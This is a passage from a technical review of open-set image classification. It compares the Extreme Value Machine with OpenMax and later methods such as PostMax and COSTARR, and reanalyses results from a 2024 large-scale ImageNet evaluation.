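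The features made a much larger difference. In the test with five unknown classes and true labels, the EVM scored 0.70 on features learned with ImageNet labels and 0.42 on self-supervised features from the same images. Adding self-supervised features from photographs of places to the ImageNet-label features raised the score from 0.70 to 0.72.

The two studies gave their networks very different amounts of labelled data, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on self-supervised features. Jafarzadeh and colleagues had labels for all 1,000 known classes. Dhamija and colleagues trained their labelled network on only the first 50 classes, and the small classifier on top reached about 63%, against 84% with SwAV. Labels therefore seem to help when they cover the classes the system has to recognise. The SwAV network was also trained on far more images, so the gap doesn't measure the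 effect of labels alone.

### Newer networks

*Open Horizons* (2025) also found large differences between features. It applied four rejection scores to features from three networks without retraining the networks. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.88 with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. It was 0.48 to 0.65 with ResNet-50 and 0.49 to 0.71 with ConvNeXt-Tiny. The choice of score changed AUROC by more than 0.2 on ConvNeXt-Tiny but by less than 0.04 on CLIP, which suggests that a better rejection rule helps less when the features are strong.

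Strong features can also make simple distance rules work well. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results for DINOv2, a self-supervised network, on a test with closely related classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a nearest-neighbour method on DINOv2 features wrongly accepted 17% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 30% for a CLIP-based method and 35% for the best method on ImageNet-trained features.

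The nearest-neighbour method needs no Weibull fit. Nobody seems to have tested the EVM on CLIP or DINOv2 features, so it isn't known whether fitting a separate curve around each training point would improve on plain distances with those features.

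## How does it compare with OpenMax on deep features?

In a large comparison from 2024, OpenMax clearly beat the EVM when the unknown classes were very different from the known ones and the system was allowed to accept only a few unknown samples. When the unknown classes were more similar to the known ones, the two methods performed about equally, and which came out ahead depended on how the network was trained and which performance measure was used. A simple threshold on the network's raw class scores, with no Weibull fit, often did at least as well as either method.

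### How OpenMax works

OpenMax replaces the softmax layer of a trained network with a layer that has an extra output for "unknown". Bendale and Boult prepare it in three steps:

1. For each class, average the network's output vectors over the training images that it classified correctly.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images to the average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest of these distances.

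The fitted distribution function F(d) estimates the probability that an input at distance d from the class mean is an outlier. It rises with distance, whereas the EVM's inclusion probability Ψ falls.

For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by their logits, the class scores that the network normally feeds into softmax. It then lowers the logits of the top R classes. If the class ranked r has logit v_r and the input lies at distance d_r from that class's mean, the revised logit is

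$$\hat v_r = v_r\left(1-\frac{R-r}{R}\,F_r(d_r)\right)$$

The amounts removed add up to the logit for "unknown", and softmax turns all the logits into probabilities. OpenMax rejects the input if "unknown" gets the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold. (The formula printed in the paper has 1 − F in place of F, which would penalise the inputs closest to the mean. The accompanying text describes the version given here.)

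Suppose there are three classes with logits 8, 3 and 1, and R = 3. Ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of 99%. If the input's outlier probabilities are 0.9 for the first class and 0.95 for the second, OpenMax changes the logits to 3.2, 2.05 and 1 and gives "unknown" a logit of 5.75. The first class's probability falls to 7%, and "unknown" gets 90%. If the outlier probability for the first class is 0.05 instead, the class's probability stays at 99%.

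Bendale and Boult used R = 10 and fitted each Weibull to the 20 largest distances. They tested OpenMax with AlexNet on 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 of unknown classes and 15,000 unrecognisable "fooling" images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the test set) than softmax with its best threshold. It rejected fooling images especially well, and these made up half of the images it was supposed to reject, so the overall gain is weaker evidence of how well it rejects ordinary photographs of unfamiliar objects.

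### One mean or many anchors?

Both methods use Weibull distributions, but they fit them to nearly opposite data.

| | OpenMax | EVM |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull fits | one per class | one per training point |
| Distances used | the largest, from a class's mean to its own samples | the smallest, halved, from an anchor to other classes |
| What it stores | one mean and a few parameters per class | the extreme vectors and their parameters |
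| What it uses at test time | distances and the network's logits | distances only |
| What looks unknown | an input farther from the mean than almost all of the class's own samples | an input beyond the likely boundary with other known classes |

OpenMax stores far less than the EVM. For 200 classes it needs 200 means, while the EVM of Rudd and colleagues kept 74,845 extreme vectors. But OpenMax needs a logit for every class, so adding a class means training a new network output, whereas the EVM can add one using features alone.

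The two methods make different mistakes. In the earlier example of an isolated class whose members all lie within 0.5 of an anchor, the EVM gave an unknown sample at distance 8 an inclusion probability of 0.99. OpenMax would fit its curve to distances of about 0.5 or less, so it would treat the same sample as almost certainly an outlier. The objection that the locations of known classes reveal little about where unknown ones will appear therefore applies to the EVM's fit but not to OpenMax's.

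OpenMax has trouble with classes that a single mean describes badly. Suppose one class has two clusters, at −5 and 5 on a line, and another known class lies at 0. The first class's mean is at 0, where it has no samples, so OpenMax's Weibull fit treats inputs there as typical of that class. The EVM has anchors at −5 and 5, with boundaries about 2.5 from each. Bendale and Boult chose a single mean for simplicity and suggested several per class as future work, giving the example of baseballs, which look different on a desk and in a pitcher's hand. The EVM goes much further by fitting a model for each training point.

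Boult helped to create both methods, but the main experiments of Rudd and colleagues don't compare them.

### The 2024 comparison

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* tested both methods on the same features. It used three tests that *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* built from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet 2012.

| Test | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
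|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | all the dog classes | other four-legged animals | distant categories such as vehicles, devices and food |
| Hunting dogs | some hunting dogs | other hunting dogs | other four-legged animals |
| Mixed | classes from several categories | more classes from the same categories | still more from the same categories |

For each test, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 network from scratch in three ways:

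- **Plain softmax** training uses only images of known classes.
- **Garbage-class** training adds one extra output for all the negatives.
- **Entropic open-set (EOS)** training teaches the network to give every known class the same probability when the image is a negative.

They then applied five post-processing methods to each network. Maximum softmax applies a threshold to the highest softmax probability, and maximum logit applies one to the highest logit. The other three were OpenMax, the EVM and PROSER. PROSER fine-tunes the network with artificial unknowns made by blending the features of different classes.

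These networks had not been trained on the unknown classes, unlike the feature networks in several earlier EVM experiments. The study used cosine distance for both the EVM and OpenMax, and computed OpenMax's class means from the deep features, one layer before the logits that Bendale and Boult had used.

For each network, the researchers tried 96 combinations of settings for OpenMax and 80 for the EVM. They chose the settings that gave the highest sum of CCRs at FPRs of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% on validation images of known and negative classes. If no threshold could reach one of these FPRs, the CCR there counted as zero.

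### Results with ordinary training

The table shows results on unknown classes for networks trained with plain softmax. The CCR is a percentage at an FPR of 10%.

| Method | Dogs, AUROC | Dogs, CCR | Hunting dogs, AUROC | Hunting dogs, CCR | Mixed, AUROC | Mixed, CCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.881 | 55.0 | 0.773 | 44.0 | 0.801 | 54.0 |
| Maximum logit | 0.969 | 65.6 | 0.852 | 50.1 | 0.836 | 51.9 |
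| OpenMax | 0.920 | 61.6 | 0.759 | 41.6 | 0.810 | 54.6 |
| EVM | 0.916 | 58.9 | 0.820 | 45.2 | 0.815 | 52.4 |
| PROSER | 0.880 | 58.5 | 0.798 | 47.4 | 0.795 | 51.8 |

In all three tests, the EVM's AUROC is higher than that of maximum softmax and lower than that of maximum logit. It is clearly higher than OpenMax's only on hunting dogs.

On the dogs test, OpenMax does much better than the EVM under stricter limits on accepting unknown samples. When the system may accept only 1% of them, OpenMax correctly labels 55% of known samples, maximum logit 50%, maximum softmax 32% and the EVM 31%. At a limit of 0.1%, OpenMax gets 28%, maximum logit 14% and the EVM 4%. OpenMax's AUROC on this test is only 0.004 higher than the EVM's, so AUROC alone would suggest that the two perform about equally. The study strongly discourages using AUROC for open-set classification, partly because it can lead to wrong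 conclusions like this one.

Across all nine combinations of test and training method, the average AUROC on unknowns is 0.846 for OpenMax and 0.844 for the EVM. The average CCR at an FPR of 10% is 54.6% for OpenMax and 51.4% for the EVM. OpenMax has the higher CCR in seven of the nine cases. The exceptions are on hunting dogs, with plain softmax and with garbage-class training. Maximum logit does better than both methods on average, with an AUROC of 0.882 and a CCR of 56.0%.

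Small differences here are weak evidence, because the tables give no error bars and each combination used only one network. Every CCR on the hunting-dogs test is a multiple of 1/1,500, so that test probably had 1,500 known images. With that many, a difference of a point or two could easily be chance.

### Where was the EVM "highly inferior"?

The study's discussion calls the EVM "highly inferior" to maximum softmax on the dogs test, which is hard to defend for plain softmax training. In that setting, the EVM has a higher AUROC and a higher CCR at an FPR of 10%. Its CCR is only about one point lower at an FPR of 1%, though at 0.1% it is 4%, against 8% for maximum softmax.

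The description fits the EOS-trained network much better. The table gives the CCR on the dogs test at a 1% FPR, with the FPR measured first on unknown classes and then on new images of the negative classes.

| Training | Maximum softmax, unknowns | OpenMax, unknowns | EVM, unknowns | Maximum softmax, negatives | OpenMax, negatives | EVM, negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 31.9 | 55.4 | 30.7 | 19.1 | 30.9 | 23.8 |
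| Garbage class | 36.5 | 55.5 | 20.4 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 27.4 |
| EOS | 40.8 | 58.6 | 3.1 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 17.6 |

EOS training helped the other two methods on both kinds of sample, but the EVM's CCR on unknowns fell to 3.1%. With the same network, the EVM still had an AUROC of 0.919 and a CCR of 60% at an FPR of 10%. The problem therefore lies in the small share of unknown samples with the highest scores, which matter most in a system that has to keep false alarms rare.

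After EOS training, no threshold could bring the EVM's FPR on unknowns down to 1% on hunting dogs or the mixed test, because too many unknown samples tied at a score of 1. Part of the problem may be numerical. Inclusion probabilities of exp(−10⁻¹²) and exp(−10⁻¹⁵) can both round to 1 even though their exponents differ. With a plain Weibull fit, a program could avoid these ties by ranking samples by (d/λ)^κ instead of Ψ.

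### Does the study's explanation hold?

*Large-Scale Evaluation* attributes the difference to the distances used to fit each method. The EVM has to predict unknown classes from the distances between known ones, and settings tuned on negatives may transfer badly to unknowns that look very different from those negatives. OpenMax uses only distances within a class, so it should handle distant unknowns well but lose its advantage when the unknowns resemble the known classes.

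The results support this account of OpenMax. At an FPR of 1%, OpenMax's CCR on unknown dogs-test samples is 18 to 23 points higher than maximum softmax's, depending on the training method. On hunting dogs, it ranges from 2 points lower to 6 points higher. On the mixed test, OpenMax is 0.3 points lower in the two cases where both methods can reach a 1% FPR.

This explanation fits the EVM less well. If the main problem were that its settings don't transfer from negatives to unknowns, the EVM should do better relative to maximum softmax on negatives than on unknowns. The table shows the EVM's CCR minus that of maximum softmax, in percentage points, at an FPR of 10%.

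| Training | Dogs, negatives | Dogs, unknowns | Hunting dogs, negatives | Hunting dogs, unknowns | Mixed, negatives | Mixed, unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | +9.8 | +4.0 | +2.4 | +1.2 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| Garbage class | −9.8 | −3.4 | −6.8 | +5.3 | −9.6 | −3.0 |
| EOS | −7.8 | −6.3 | −12.5 | −5.3 | −10.6 | −2.0 |

With plain softmax training, the EVM's lead shrinks in the first two tests when unknowns replace negatives, as expected. It shrinks most on dogs, where unknowns and negatives differ most. On the mixed test, where they are similar, the lead hardly changes.

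With the other two kinds of training, the EVM does worse on negatives in all six cases, even though the researchers had tuned it on images from those same negative classes. Some of this is expected, because garbage-class and EOS training use the negatives to improve the outputs that maximum softmax relies on. But the result means the EVM's problem existed before any unknown class appeared. During tuning on the dogs test, the best EVM setting for the EOS network had a CCR sum of 1.43, compared with 2.29 for OpenMax.

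### Why might EOS training hurt the EVM?

A likely reason is that EOS training stores information in the length of the feature vectors, which cosine distance ignores. According to the study, this training tends to give negative samples features with small magnitudes. The logits are weighted sums of the features, so they shrink too, which makes the softmax probabilities more equal.

Suppose a known dog has a logit of 10 for its own class and 0 for the other 115 dog classes. Softmax gives the right class a probability of 99.5%. If a negative sample's feature vector points in the same direction but is a tenth as long, its highest logit is 1 and its highest probability is 2.3%. Maximum softmax and maximum logit both separate the two samples easily, but the EVM gives them identical scores because their feature vectors point in the same direction.

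In this study, OpenMax also computes its outlier probabilities from cosine distance, but it only uses them to modify the logits, which still reflect the vector's length. That could explain why OpenMax benefits from EOS training and the EVM doesn't.

The tuning results fit this account. On the dogs test with a distance multiplier of 0.7, the EVM could get the FPR on the negatives down to 1% if the network was trained with plain softmax and the tail had at least 25 points. With the EOS network, it couldn't get the FPR down to 10%, so more than a tenth of the negatives must have scored about 1. In all three tests, the best multiplier after EOS training was 0.2, the second-lowest value tried, which suggests that only very tight boundaries could keep the negatives out.

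This is an inference from the results, because the study didn't run the EVM with straight-line distance. Rudd and colleagues found that straight-line distance worked badly on AlexNet features, so switching to it might solve one problem but create another. The idea could also be tested by multiplying the EVM's score by some function of the vector's length.

### Was the comparison fair to the EVM?

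The EVM's tails in this study contained only points of known classes, so the EVM had no direct access to the negatives during fitting, while the network's outputs benefited from them under two of the three training methods. The researchers acknowledge that they could have added the negatives as points of other classes, as Günther and colleagues had done for faces. They expect that this might make the EVM more stable, at least on negatives.

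The limit on the tail size τ probably mattered less. The largest tail tried, 1,000 points, worked best in four of the nine cases, so larger tails might have helped. But on the dogs test with plain softmax training, increasing the tail from 25 to 1,000 points raised the best CCR sum only from 1.44 to 1.51.

OpenMax also needed large tails. With plain softmax and garbage-class training, the best tail size was always 750 or 1,000, although the mixed test had only about 1,000 training images per class. A tail that contains most of a class is hardly a set of extreme values, so extreme value theory justifies these OpenMax fits no better than it justifies the EVM's.

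Both methods worked best with rescaled distances, which suggests that they share a weakness. OpenMax needed its distances within a class multiplied by 1.5 to 2.3, while the EVM usually needed its distances between classes reduced to less than half. The researchers suspect this is because they fitted both methods to the network's training images, whose features may not be distributed like those of new images. If a network packs its training images tightly around their class means, new images of the same classes will tend to land farther out. The researchers plan to try fitting both methods to separate validation images, which might help either of them.

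### Where do the two methods stand now?

Later work has moved to methods that combine deep features with the network's logits. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced PostMax in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*. PostMax divides the highest logit by the length of the feature vector and uses extreme value theory to turn the result into a probability. They also proposed operational open-set accuracy, a measure that requires the user to choose a threshold with one set of stand-in unknowns and apply it unchanged to the test data. This prevents the tuning on test data that inflates many published results.

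*COSTARR*, from August 2025, reports better results than PostMax on five networks trained on ImageNet. Its main tables also include maximum softmax, maximum logit, SCALE and NNGuide, but not OpenMax or the EVM. The paper says that neither of these was much better than a good closed-set classifier, but it bases this on earlier work, not on a new test. The judgement still carries some weight because Boult co-wrote *COSTARR* and the papers on OpenMax and the EVM, and Scheirer co-wrote the EVM paper.

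The method in *COSTARR* has more in common with OpenMax than with the EVM. It stores one mean per class, calculated from correctly classified training images, and it uses the logits. Instead of fitting a Weibull distribution, it does the following:

1. Find the class with the highest logit.
2. Multiply each feature by the weight that the network's final layer gives it for that class.
3. Join these products to the original features in one long vector and compute its cosine similarity to the class's mean vector.
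4. Multiply the similarity by the logit, after rescaling both to lie between 0 and 1.

*COSTARR* argues that a small weight hides a feature from the logit, even though an unusual value of that feature may indicate an unknown class. It considers OpenMax and the EVM weaker because they ignore the information in these weights. This is true of the EVM and agrees with the EOS results, but it is only partly true of OpenMax, which modifies logits that already depend on the weights.

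The table gives some of the results on NINCO, a collection of images chosen not to overlap with the ImageNet classes. The score is the area under the curve of CCR against FPR, and higher is better. Hiera-H is a much newer and larger network than ResNet-50.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.706 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.664 | 0.760 |
| PostMax | 0.624 | 0.784 |
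| Similarity to class means, features only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.812 |

On this measure, maximum softmax beats maximum logit here, as it does for every network and set of unknowns in the main results. But maximum logit was usually ahead in the 2024 comparison, so its lead over OpenMax and the EVM may not carry over to other networks and unknown classes.

The fourth row, the most relevant to OpenMax, comes from a simplified COSTARR that assigns each image to the class with the most similar mean and uses that similarity as the score, without logits or final-layer weights. This is close to OpenMax's distance step without the Weibull fit. It beats both simple thresholds and PostMax on these two networks, and on Hiera-H it nearly matches the full method, so class means are evidently still useful on modern features. *COSTARR* includes no version with a Weibull fit, so its results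 don't show whether one would improve on plain similarity.
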